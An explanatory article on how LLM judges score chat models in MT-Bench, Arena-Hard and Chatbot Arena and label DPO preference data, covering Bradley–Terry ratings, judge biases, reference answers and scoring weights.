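# LLM judges for instruction following: MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and the labelling of DPO training data

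## Why chat models are graded by other models

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade or compare the answers of other language models. Developers of chat models use LLM judges for evaluation and training. In evaluation, they combine the judge's verdicts into a score, as in the benchmarks MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. In training, they use the verdicts to label one answer as better than another, then train a model towards the better answers, often with direct preference optimisation (DPO). People did both kinds of judging first, and researchers still check LLM judges against human judgment.

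### Open-ended instructions

Much of what people ask of a chat model has no single right answer. The test set in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a request for an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, with cultural experiences and must-see attractions. Many different posts would satisfy this request, while others would be dull or omit the attractions. A reader could usually say which of two posts is better, even with no correct post to compare them against.

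Older benchmarks mostly avoid the problem by using questions with short, checkable answers. MMLU, one of the best known, is a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and a program compares the model's choices with the answer key. This method is inexpensive and anyone can repeat it, but it reveals little about how a model responds when a person asks it for something. Zheng and colleagues gave an MMLU question about the Federal Reserve buying bonds to two models: LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training as an assistant, and Vicuna-13B, which is LLaMA-13B after further training on conversations. Both correctly answered that the money supply would increase. The models were then asked to give three examples of how this affects the user's daily life. LLaMA-13B repeated "increasing the money supply" three times with small variations, while Vicuna-13B wrote a few sentences each on interest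 rates, inflation and employment.

The same gap appears in their scores. LLaMA-13B and the smaller Vicuna-7B are nearly tied on MMLU, at 47.0 and 47.1, but score 2.61 and 6.00 out of 10 on MT-Bench. This evidence is somewhat circular, because GPT-4 assigned the MT-Bench scores. Taken alone, they show only that GPT-4's ratings of these models differ from their MMLU results. But the team also collected human votes on six models, including LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, and the win rates from those votes closely matched the ones from LLM judges.

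Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation, fail for another reason. They measure how many words and short phrases an answer shares with a reference text. This works tolerably when good answers resemble each other, as two translations of one sentence do. But two good posts about Hawaii may share little wording, and a bad post that reuses the reference's phrases would score well.

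### What a program can check

In the second turn of the Hawaii task, the user asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A few lines of code can check that. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a benchmark built from instructions that code can check. Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more instructions drawn from 25 types, such as staying within a word count, putting the entire output in JSON (a structured data format), using no commas, or finishing with an exact phrase.

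Even these can be hard to check. If a model is told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and puts that sentence in bold, a plain text match fails because of the asterisks that mark the bold type. Zhou and colleagues therefore report both a strict score, which uses the response as it stands, and a loose one. For the loose score, the program also tries removing the formatting marks, the first line and the last line, in every combination, and accepts the response if any version passes. This produces some false passes, since deleting the first line can bring an overlong answer under its word limit. The two scores were close for GPT-4 in late 2023, which followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts on the strict count and 79.3% on the loose one.

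Developers also use these checks in training. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a report on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, describes a training reward that comes directly from the IFEval checker. One sample prompt asks for tips on managing stress during a pandemic, with at least three bullet points and fewer than 100 words. A response that passes both checks earns 1, and any other response earns 0. Neither check tests whether the response is about stress, so three short bullet points on an unrelated topic would earn the full reward for instruction following.

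Instructions that a program can't check need judgment. Zhou and colleagues give "write with a funny tone" as an example of an instruction with an unclear standard, and some of their own prompts contain a similar part. One asks for a funny, memorable name for a new time zone and requires the model to first repeat the request word for word. The program can verify the repetition, but a reader has to judge whether "Timey-Wimey" is funny.

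A model that does better on one kind of benchmark can do worse on another. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares methods for picking a small, high-quality subset of training data. Training on the subsets improved results on benchmarks of knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full data set gave consistently better results on IFEval, which checks answers with a program. A developer who wants to know how well a model follows instructions therefore needs both a program and a judge's opinion on whatever the program cannot check.

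### Human votes and Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that has collected such opinions since 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the models, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes from people who already know the names do not count towards the ranking.

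Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because it is hard to hold thousands of strangers to one grading scale. Later evidence supports this choice. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed in the meantime. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" rose from 15.5% to 23.3% because people had become harder to please. Yet among the votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat through 2024. Comparisons therefore seem much less sensitive than absolute verdicts to changes in graders' expectations.

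A pile of votes is not yet a ranking. Models meet different opponents, and a raw win rate flatters a model that mostly met weak ones. Arena handles this with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor $i$ a single strength $s_i$ and derives the chance of a win from the difference in strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(s_j - s_i)}$$

If model A has strength 1.2 and model B has 0.4, then $s_j - s_i$ is −0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, and A's chance of winning is 1/1.45, or about 69%. Two models of equal strength each have a one-half chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the strengths, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. Chiang and colleagues therefore fix one model's strength at zero and measure the others relative to it. The formula also gives probabilities for pairs that no user has seen together. If model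 C has strength −0.1, A should beat C about 79% of the time.

Arena estimates each model's strength using logistic regression, which finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Giving each model a single number is a simplification, because the strength of a model that is excellent at code and poor at verse depends on how often users asked for each.

Arena rescales the strengths to look like chess ratings, which doesn't change the predictions. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520. With a seven-point lead, Carbon would be expected to beat Argon only slightly more than half the time.

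### Too slow for daily work

Developers training a chat model save many checkpoints, or versions from different training stages or settings, and want to know within a day which is best. Users' votes arrive too slowly for that. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before its rating counts as stable under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

A rating is still fairly imprecise after several thousand votes. Arena lists one Google model with a margin of ±10 points after 4,273 votes, and an Anthropic model with ±3 after 84,375. Checkpoints from one training run often differ by less than rival companies' products do, so telling them apart takes more votes.

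In early 2024, Chatbot Arena received 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day across all models. Testing twenty checkpoints with 1,000 votes each would have used all of its votes for roughly ten to twenty days. Arena has far more traffic now, but it also has hundreds of models to rank. Recruiting annotators directly doesn't solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues used 58 people, mostly graduate students, to collect about 3,000 votes on six models, and they call human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly".

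### The LLM judge

Instead, they asked a strong language model, an approach they named "LLM-as-a-judge". They had already tried it in a blog post in March 2023, and other groups were trying it around the same time, but nobody had studied it systematically.

In pairwise comparison, the basic method, the judge's prompt contains one instruction and two answers, and the judge must pick the better answer or declare a tie. In single-answer grading, the prompt contains one instruction and one answer, and the judge scores the answer, for example from 1 to 10. Either prompt can also include a reference solution, which helps with grading mathematics.

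The choice between comparing and scoring depends partly on how much judging each requires. Comparing every model with every other takes 15 pairings for six models and 190 for twenty, whereas scoring takes only one pass per model. But scores can miss small differences between two answers, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to shift more than comparisons do when a newer model replaces the judge.

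In 2023, the argument for using strong chat models as judges was that many had already been trained on human preferences, and so had learned much of what people like. This made it plausible that their verdicts would match people's, but did not establish it, so Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human voters. They found that GPT-4 agreed with the voters about as often as the voters agreed with each other, but that it also had biases, such as favouring whichever answer came first.

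GPT-4 was the standard judge in 2023. In 2026, the judges are newer general-purpose models, such as Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, and reward models, which are trained on preference data to output only a score for an answer. Arena now uses a reward model trained on millions of its users' votes. It can rank a new model in under an hour instead of days, and it predicts people's preferences 8–10% more accurately than the three general-purpose models above. Those judges struggle when two strong models answer a hard prompt and neither answer is clearly better. Arena labels the reward model's scores as automatic and updates them once it has enough human votes.

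### One verdict, two uses

Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 both models' answers from the Federal Reserve conversation. GPT-4 favoured Vicuna-13B and briefly explained why.

On a benchmark, that verdict counts as one win for Vicuna-13B. Verdicts on many questions are combined into a win rate or a Bradley–Terry strength. The prompts can come from real users, as in Arena-Hard, which LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) introduced as a way to build tests from live Arena data.

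For training, the developer stores the question with the two answers and labels Vicuna-13B's answer "chosen" and LLaMA-13B's "rejected". DPO uses many thousands of these preference pairs to adjust a model, without a separate reward model, so that chosen answers become more likely relative to rejected ones. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, stress that training and arena-style evaluation share one paired-comparison structure. In training, the same Bradley–Terry formula applies to answers instead of models. Each answer to a prompt has a hidden reward $r$, and the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends on the difference between the two rewards.

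However, a judging error that doesn't affect a benchmark result can still matter in training data. GPT-4 called Vicuna-13B's answer accurate, even though it wrongly claimed that rates on mortgages and car loans may go up when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. Bond purchases push interest rates down. GPT-4 was still right to prefer this answer, because LLaMA-13B's was useless, so the error doesn't change the benchmark result. But if the two answers are used as a preference pair, the next model learns to favour an answer that contains the false claim.

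## Scoring a model with MT-Bench

MT-Bench consists of 80 questions, each with a follow-up message. The model answers both, an LLM judge grades each answer from 1 to 10, and the average grade is the model's score. Zheng and colleagues wrote the questions by hand in 2023 and used GPT-4 as the judge.

### The questions

MT-Bench has ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction (pulling information out of a text), reasoning, maths, coding, science and engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), the blog post that launched the benchmark, the team chose the categories after analysing two months of users' prompts on Chatbot Arena. The questions are new, and the team made them challenging in order to tell models apart.

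One maths question defines f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), which is 32 − 18 − 14 = 0. The second message asks for an x at which f(x) = 0, so a model that got the first part right can reuse that result and answer x = 2. In another question, the user asks how inflation, unemployment and GDP are related, then asks for the explanation again "like I'm five". A model needs the earlier part of the conversation to respond to either follow-up.

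### From 160 grades to one score

The judge grades the two answers in separate calls. The first call contains the first question and its answer. The second contains the whole conversation and an instruction to focus on the last answer. The standard prompt tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but it does not define the difference between a 6 and a 7. The judge writes a short explanation, then its grade in double square brackets so that a script can extract it.

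Zheng and colleagues chose to show the judge the whole conversation because it mixed up the assistants' earlier answers when they tried splitting the two turns into separate prompts. In one pairwise comparison with split prompts, the user asked for five artworks to turn into activities for children, and then for a concrete plan for "your second example". Assistant A's second example was Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory*, and A wrote a plan for it. GPT-4 took "second example" to mean the *Mona Lisa*, from Assistant B's list, and gave B the win. Such errors became much less common once the judge saw both conversations in full.

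If $s_{q,1}$ and $s_{q,2}$ are the grades for the first and second answers to question $q$, the model's score is the mean of all 160 grades:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{160}\sum_{q=1}^{80}\left(s_{q,1}+s_{q,2}\right)$$

Suppose the benchmark had only two questions, and a model scored 9 and 6 on the two turns of the first question and 8 and 3 on the two turns of the second. Its overall score would be 26/4, or 6.5. Averaging the first-turn average of 8.5 and the second-turn average of 4.5 gives the same result. For Vicuna-7B, LMSYS reported turn averages of 6.69 and 5.30, and their mean rounds to the model's overall score of 6.00.

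A single grade hardly moves the total. Raising one answer from 2 to 10 adds only 0.05, and a lead of 0.1 over another model amounts to 16 grade points spread over 160 answers. (Whether so small a lead means anything is a statistical question, which comes up after Arena-Hard.)

The average also doesn't show on which turn a model loses points. WizardLM-13B and WizardLM-30B, two open models from 2023, scored almost the same on the first turn, at 7.12 and 7.13. On the second turn, the 13B model fell to 5.59 and the 30B model only to 6.89. Someone choosing between them for long conversations would want to see the score for each turn.

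### Scores, comparisons and reference answers

Single-answer grading, the format described so far, needs the fewest judge calls, at 160 per model or 960 for six models. Comparing every pair of the six takes 2,400 comparisons, or 4,800 calls if the judge grades each pair in both orders. For twenty models, single-answer grading takes 3,200 calls and pairwise grading in both orders takes 60,800. LMSYS used single-answer grading for its leaderboard, which started with 28 models.

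Pairwise comparison is more sensitive than single-answer grading, since a judge may still prefer one of two answers that both deserve an 8. Zheng and colleagues compared the two formats by converting GPT-4's single grades into verdicts, with the higher grade as the winner, and checking them against GPT-4's direct comparisons. On the first turn, the verdicts agreed 97% of the time when both formats produced a winner. With ties included, agreement fell to 70%, because one format often produced a tie where the other produced a winner.

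*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured how much of the variation in verdicts comes from the models under test rather than from the questions, the judges or chance. When judges scored answers to MT-Bench questions with a generic 0-to-5 rubric, the models accounted for 4.8% of the variation. Using MT-Bench's own prompts, scale and reference answers raised that to 8.4%, which is a good reason to use them unaltered. In a smaller experiment with pairwise comparisons against a fixed baseline, the models' share was 35.7%, and still 17.5% to 19.8% without the 2023 models. That experiment used only about a dozen models and some twenty questions, so the figures are rough, but the advantage over single scores is large.

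Comparisons should also hold up better under a new judge, because strictness alone doesn't change which of two answers is better.

Pairwise comparison introduces position bias, because judges tend to favour an answer for where it appears in the prompt. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B about business etiquette in Japan, it rated whichever came first as more detailed. To correct for this, Zheng and colleagues ran every comparison twice, with the answers swapped, and counted a win only if the judge preferred the same answer both times. All other results, including the etiquette example, counted as ties. This rule doubles the number of judgements and does not distinguish pairs that the judge rates as equal from pairs on which its verdict changes with the order. An alternative that needs half as many judgements is to judge each pair once, in a random order. Over many comparisons,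 neither model then benefits from its position, although any individual verdict may still be wrong.

In reference-guided grading, the judge starts by comparing the answers with a reference solution. This works with either format. Someone has to produce each solution once, and the longer prompts cost a little more. The method only makes sense for questions with a correct answer, so MT-Bench uses it for maths, reasoning and coding.

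### How a judge accepts a wrong answer

Zheng and colleagues added reference solutions because GPT-4 made errors when grading arithmetic problems that it could solve. In one example, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. One assistant answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 correctly calculated the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and marked the second assistant correct. It produced the right total, $280, when given the question without the assistants' answers.

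To see how often this happens, the team took ten maths questions with answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B and had GPT-4 judge each pair in both orders, making 20 judgments. A judgment failed if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct. They tried three prompts:

| Prompt | Failed judgments |
|---|---|
| Default | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-4 solves the problem first, in the same prompt | 6 of 20 |
| GPT-4 sees a solution it wrote earlier, in a separate call | 3 of 20 |

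The second prompt helps, but the judge can already see the assistants' answers when it starts solving the problem. In another of the paper's examples, the question is how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. There are 19, from −14 to 4. One assistant found the right range but counted 20 integers in it. GPT-4 was told to solve the problem independently, but it repeated that assistant's working almost word for word, including the miscount, and then marked the correct answer wrong.

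With the third prompt, GPT-4 writes its own solution before it sees either answer, so it can't copy faulty working from them. It then mostly has to check whether each answer matches its solution. The experiment is small, and the second and third prompts differ by only three judgments, so the fall from 14 failures to 3 is the more reliable result.

The method can't help when the judge is unable to solve the problem, because the reference is then wrong too and may lead the judge to penalise correct answers. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) found errors in 13 of MT-Bench's 30 reference answers for reasoning, maths and coding, and points to a corrected set. A developer who runs MT-Bench should check which set their copy contains.

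### What the score measures

The clearest evidence about what MT-Bench rewards comes from a training experiment. Zheng and colleagues took conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a sharing site and kept those with at least three turns written by GPT-4. They sorted these into 3,000 clusters of similar conversations and selected the most central one from each. They fine-tuned the base model LLaMA-7B on these 3,000 conversations and, separately, on the full collection, which has about 77 times as much text.

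| Model | Training text (tokens) | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, no fine-tuning | – | 2.74 | 35.2 |
| Fine-tuned on 3,000 conversations | 4.8 million | 5.95 | 37.3 |
| Fine-tuned on the full collection | 370 million | 6.00 | 47.1 |

The 3,000 conversations more than doubled the MT-Bench score and barely changed the result on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge exam. The rest of the data added nearly ten points on MMLU but only 0.05 on MT-Bench. The small set taught the model to behave like an assistant, by answering the question at reasonable length instead of repeating itself, and probably taught it little about the world. Zheng and colleagues describe this as learning a style that GPT-4 prefers. Knowledge without that behaviour does little to raise the MT-Bench score. LLaMA-13B beats LLaMA-7B by almost 12 points on MMLU, yet scores slightly lower on MT-Bench.

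A good chat style raises a model's score only up to a point, though. GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 and GPT-4 8.99, well above any Vicuna model. LMSYS found that Vicuna-13B fell behind mainly in extraction, coding and maths, where a pleasant manner doesn't produce the right answer. A low MT-Bench score may only mean that nobody has trained the model to chat, while differences between higher scores probably reflect ability more.

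The 5.95 may overstate the model's quality. GPT-4 both wrote the training conversations and graded the result, so the model may have scored higher because its answers resembled GPT-4's. Length may also have raised the score. Alpaca-7B, which Stanford researchers trained from the same base model on a similar amount of text, scored 4.54, but its training answers averaged 65 tokens, compared with 343 in the 3,000 conversations. The experiment can't show how much of the difference came from better answers and how much from a bias in GPT-4's grading toward longer ones.

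The single number also mixes accuracy, relevance and creativity, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it largely ignores safety.

### MT-Bench in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use MT-Bench, sometimes in altered forms. Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) used a synthetic speech version to test a small multimodal model. The judge was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, with separate prompts for each turn and for maths and code. Others now use the benchmark to test judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 LLM judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons that people had already labelled.

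*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models answer the questions and then grade one another's answers and their own. Each column below gives one judge's scores.

| Model graded | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 |
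| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the three strongest models all score above 9.6. A judge that used only 9s and 10s would have to give 88% of answers a 10 to produce an average of 9.88. Scores are this high partly because the questions date from 2023, when GPT-4 already scored 8.99 out of 10, and few of them are difficult for newer models. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's grades varied far less from question to question than Qwen 2.5 7B's, as one would expect if hardly any questions still lower a strong model's score. The format probably also raises scores, because a judge that sees one good answer on its own, with no description of what a 10 requires, has little reason to take points off.

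The crowding also depends on the judge. GPT-5.2 was stricter and spread the same three models between 7.91 and 8.67. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MT-Bench* page, part of a database of evaluation results, lists the benchmark as not saturated, but it uses GPT-4's ratings of 34 chat models. As a judge, Qwen 2.5 7B apparently couldn't tell the answers apart. It scored all five models, itself included, within 0.15 of each other, even though the other judges all ranked it last. Its scores were around 8, so a ceiling doesn't explain the narrow range.

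Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges, so that each one grades an equal share of the answers. Every model then gets the same mix of strict and lenient grading, and the number of calls is no higher than with a single judge. Rotation can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

### Scores from different judge versions

Two versions of the same judge can score the same answers differently. *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that one model's answers averaged 3.36 with GPT-4 as the judge, but the same answers averaged 2.48 with GPT-4 Turbo, a drop of 26%.

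*SimPO* (2024), which introduces an alternative to DPO, gives MT-Bench scores from both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo for four starting models and the versions trained from them. GPT-4 Turbo's scores were always lower, but the gap ranged from 0.9 to 1.7 points, so a fixed correction wouldn't make the two judges' scores comparable. The judges also sometimes ranked models differently. GPT-4 gave Llama-3-Instruct 8.1 before SimPO training and 8.0 after it, while GPT-4 Turbo gave 6.9 and 7.0. Differences of 0.1 may be noise, but a paper that used only one judge would have reported a small loss or a small gain depending on which it chose.

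Reference answers and the judge can change at the same time. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* says that scores on its corrected MT-Bench are about 0.8 points lower on average than on the original. The corrected version also uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, so this difference doesn't show how much the corrected answers alone affected scores.

The safe procedure is to keep the models' answers and regrade them all with the same judge version, prompts and references. Copying an older model's score from its paper is safe only if all three match, and often there is no way to check. Of the papers Anand audited that compared systems with an LLM judge, 91% named the judge model, but only 39% gave its version.

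## Scoring a model with Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard scores a model by how often its answers beat those of a fixed baseline model. The prompts are difficult requests that people typed into Chatbot Arena, and an LLM judge compares the two models' answers to each one. The difficult prompts and paired comparisons are meant to separate strong models, which score close together at the top of MT-Bench, where the questions are easy for them and the judge grades each answer alone. Version 0.1 came out in April 2024 with 500 prompts, and version 2.0 followed in 2025 with 750.

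### Picking prompts from Chatbot Arena

Experts can write harder questions than MT-Bench's, but this is expensive. GPQA, a set of 500 multiple-choice questions written by specialists, cost more than $120,000. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a cheaper method called BenchBuilder, which uses language models to select demanding prompts from those people have already written.

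The team started with 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts. Then they grouped the rest by topic. An embedding model turned each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings got similar numbers, and a clustering algorithm used these to find about 4,000 groups.

GPT-4-Turbo checked every prompt for seven qualities: a specific, well-defined output, a need for domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy, and a real-world application. A prompt's score is the number of qualities it has. BenchBuilder dropped prompts that scored below 6 and clusters whose mean score was below 5. The mean must include the dropped prompts, because otherwise it could never be below 6. The LMSYS blog post gives the cluster cut-off as 6. More than 500 clusters remained, and the team took two prompts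 from each of 250 clusters chosen at random, so that no popular topic would dominate the benchmark.

The prompt "Who was the president of the US in 1975" fails because it has only four of the seven qualities. It is specific, needs domain knowledge and an accurate answer, and concerns the real world. Its cluster, on US presidents, has a mean of only 3.2. A request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video and displays the number has all seven qualities and passes. Its cluster has a mean of 5.5.

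A physics problem about an accelerating airplane also passes, with six of the qualities. It has one correct answer, a speed of about 98 m/s and a force of 250,000 newtons, so a program could grade it. BenchBuilder selects for prompts that are hard to answer well, and some of those are not open-ended.

Li and colleagues checked GPT-4-Turbo's labels against the majority vote of three other models on 200 prompts and found 85.6% agreement. The check included no human labels, so the models could all be making the same mistakes about what makes a prompt complex. In a more convincing test, the team sampled 50 prompts at each score from 0 to 7 and used them to compare pairs of stronger and weaker models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The stronger model's advantage grew with the prompt score, so higher-scoring prompts are better for telling models apart.

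Labelling all 200,000 prompts with GPT-4-Turbo cost about $500. Llama 3 70B, an open model, would have cost about $45, and the prompts it selected worked about as well in a smaller comparison. The team also used BenchBuilder on data from outside Chatbot Arena, building a second benchmark of 250 prompts from 150,000 in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

### One judgment

In version 0.1, the baseline model is GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and the default judge is GPT-4-Turbo. The judge's prompt contains the user's request and two answers, labelled A and B. Under its instructions, the judge first writes its own answer, then compares both answers with it and corrects any mistakes. It then considers whether each answer is helpful, relevant, concise and, where it matters, creative, and whether it leaves out anything important. If the request is ambiguous, an answer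 that asks for clarification counts as more helpful than one that guesses.

The judge ends with one of five verdicts: A is significantly better, A is slightly better, the two are about equal, B is slightly better, or B is significantly better.

In one example from the paper, the user asks for a folk tune in ABC notation, a plain-text format for music. Answer A comes from GPT-4 and answer B from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judge writes its own tune in D major, describes both answers, and decides that A is slightly better because it has the more traditional structure, with two distinct parts.

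The judge wrongly cites the repeat signs as evidence that GPT-4's tune has two parts, when they enclose the whole tune as a single section. It also finds no significant mistakes in either answer. Both tunes are marked as 4/4, or four beats to a bar, but GPT-4's bars have two beats and GPT-3.5's have three. The judge's own tune, in 3/4, mostly has bars of the right length, so it could apparently write the notation but didn't check the other two tunes against it. The verdict may still be right, since both answers contain the same kind of error.

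Writing its own answer first is meant to give the judge something to check the models' answers against, but both of those answers are already in the prompt when it starts writing. In MT-Bench's maths experiment, a judge that worked this way accepted more wrong answers than one given a solution written in a separate call. A separate call would add little computation here, because the judge would need to answer each prompt only once and could reuse that answer for every model.

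Newer judges make such errors too. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, used GPT-4.1 to compare GPT-4.1 mini with o3-mini on the hard prompts of version 2.0. One programming prompt included three worked examples, which Yorke used to test both models' programs. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and o3-mini's passed all three, but the judge gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win. When Yorke repeated the judgment three months later, o3-mini won. This single case doesn't establish an error rate.

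Yorke also tested a shorter prompt that asked the judge for only its verdict. Ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts, while the winner reversed on only 4%. Writing out a comparison seems mainly to make GPT-4.1 choose between answers it would otherwise rate as equal. But the shorter prompt also dropped several other instructions, and there were no human labels to show whether the extra choices were good.

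### Swapping the order

To offset position bias, Arena-Hard runs each comparison twice, with the answers swapped. Five hundred prompts therefore produce 1,000 judgments per model.

When the verdicts from the two answer orders conflict, MT-Bench's pairwise method records a tie, while Arena-Hard keeps them as separate games. If the judge slightly prefers whichever answer comes first, each model gets one win, which has the same effect as a tie. If it strongly prefers the evaluated model in one order and slightly prefers the baseline in the other, the evaluated model comes out ahead, because strong verdicts count for more.

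### From verdicts to a score

An adapted copy of the version 0.1 scoring script on Hugging Face counts each strong win or loss three times and each slight win or loss once. A tie counts as half a win. Yorke reports the same weights for version 2.0.

Suppose a model receives these 1,000 verdicts:

| Verdict on the model's answer | Games | Weight | Weighted wins | Weighted games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
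| Significantly better | 200 | 3 | 600 | 600 |
| Slightly better | 350 | 1 | 350 | 350 |
| Tie | 150 | 1 | 75 | 150 |
| Slightly worse | 200 | 1 | 0 | 200 |
| Significantly worse | 100 | 3 | 0 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 1,025 | 1,600 |

The weighted win rate is 1,025/1,600, or 64.1%. If 100 of the slight losses became strong ones, the number of wins, draws and losses would stay the same, but the total weight would rise to 1,800 and the model's score would fall to 56.9%. LMSYS chose the five-step scale so that big losses would lower a model's score more than small ones, which it found useful for separating models.

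Arena-Hard then fits the Bradley–Terry model. The baseline's strength is fixed at zero, so a model of strength $s$ has a predicted probability of $1/(1+\exp(-s))$ of beating the baseline.

All of the model's games are against the baseline, so the best fit is the strength at which this predicted chance equals the observed win rate $w$. Solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \log\frac{w}{1-w}$$

For the example above, $s$ is log(0.641/0.359), or about 0.58. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on the paper's leaderboard, had a win rate of 79.3%, so its $s$ is log(0.793/0.207), or about 1.34.

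Since $s$ always rises with $w$, ranking models by strength gives the same order as ranking them by win rate. The final step converts each strength back into a win rate against the baseline, which is the same win rate the fit started with. With a single baseline, the fit can't make scores more stable than plain win rates, because each model's strength depends only on its own games. LMSYS describes the Bradley–Terry scores as more stable, but any difference must come from the weights. The fit becomes useful when it includes other variables, as in style control, which estimates strength with length and formatting held equal.

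As on Chatbot Arena, the strengths can also be used to predict results between models that the judge never compared. Llama 3.1 405B had a win rate of 69.3%, which corresponds to a strength of 0.81. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strength is about 0.53 higher, so it should win about 63% of the weighted games between them. This prediction assumes that preferences fit a single scale, which they don't always do, and a different baseline could change the result.

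### How much the weights matter

The threefold weight is a design choice that changes the scores considerably. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page averages the version 0.1 verdicts on an evenly spaced scale, where a slight win is worth 0.75 and a strong win 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 0.666 there, compared with 79.3% under Arena-Hard's weights. It also falls just behind the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scores 0.668, whereas Arena-Hard puts it ahead by 79.3% to 79.2%. These margins are too small for the change of order to mean much. The 13-point drop matters more to anyone who reads 79.3% as the share of prompts on which people would prefer Claude's answer.

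The weights also make scores depend on how readily a judge uses the strong labels. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4-Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the new judge tended not to call either answer significantly better. It sometimes identified an error in code or mathematics but treated it as minor, even when the error ruined the final answer. The score of Yi-34B, an open model, rose from 23.1% to 46.6%. Turning a strong loss into a slight one cuts its weight by two thirds, so a lenient judge raises a weak model's score even if it picks the same winners. The two judges also disagreed about some winners, and the published scores don't show how much of Yi-34B's gain came from each cause.

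### What an evaluation costs

Li and colleagues priced a version 0.1 evaluation at $20, and LMSYS priced it at $25, compared with about $10 for MT-Bench. At these 2024 prices, each Arena-Hard judgment costs roughly two cents. Testing twenty checkpoints would cost $400 to $500, which a development team can afford far more easily than 20,000 human votes.

Using a single baseline reduces the number of comparisons. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard version 2.0. Comparing every pair of models took 173,250 comparisons per judge, while comparing each model with one baseline takes about 16,500. A new model only has to be compared with the baseline, and existing scores don't change.

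### Version 2.0

Version 2.0 dates from spring 2025. LMArena, the team behind Chatbot Arena, updated its *Arena-Hard-Auto* collection on 24 April 2025 and the collection's data set on 1 May. The file history of *arena-hard-viewer*, LMArena's tool for browsing the judge's verdicts, also includes a version 2.0 release.

The new version has 500 fresh hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, all from Chatbot Arena. Yorke counts 253 coding and 247 mathematics prompts in the hard set. For that set, o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, replaces GPT-4-0314 as the baseline. A score of 50% therefore means matching a much stronger model than before, and scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

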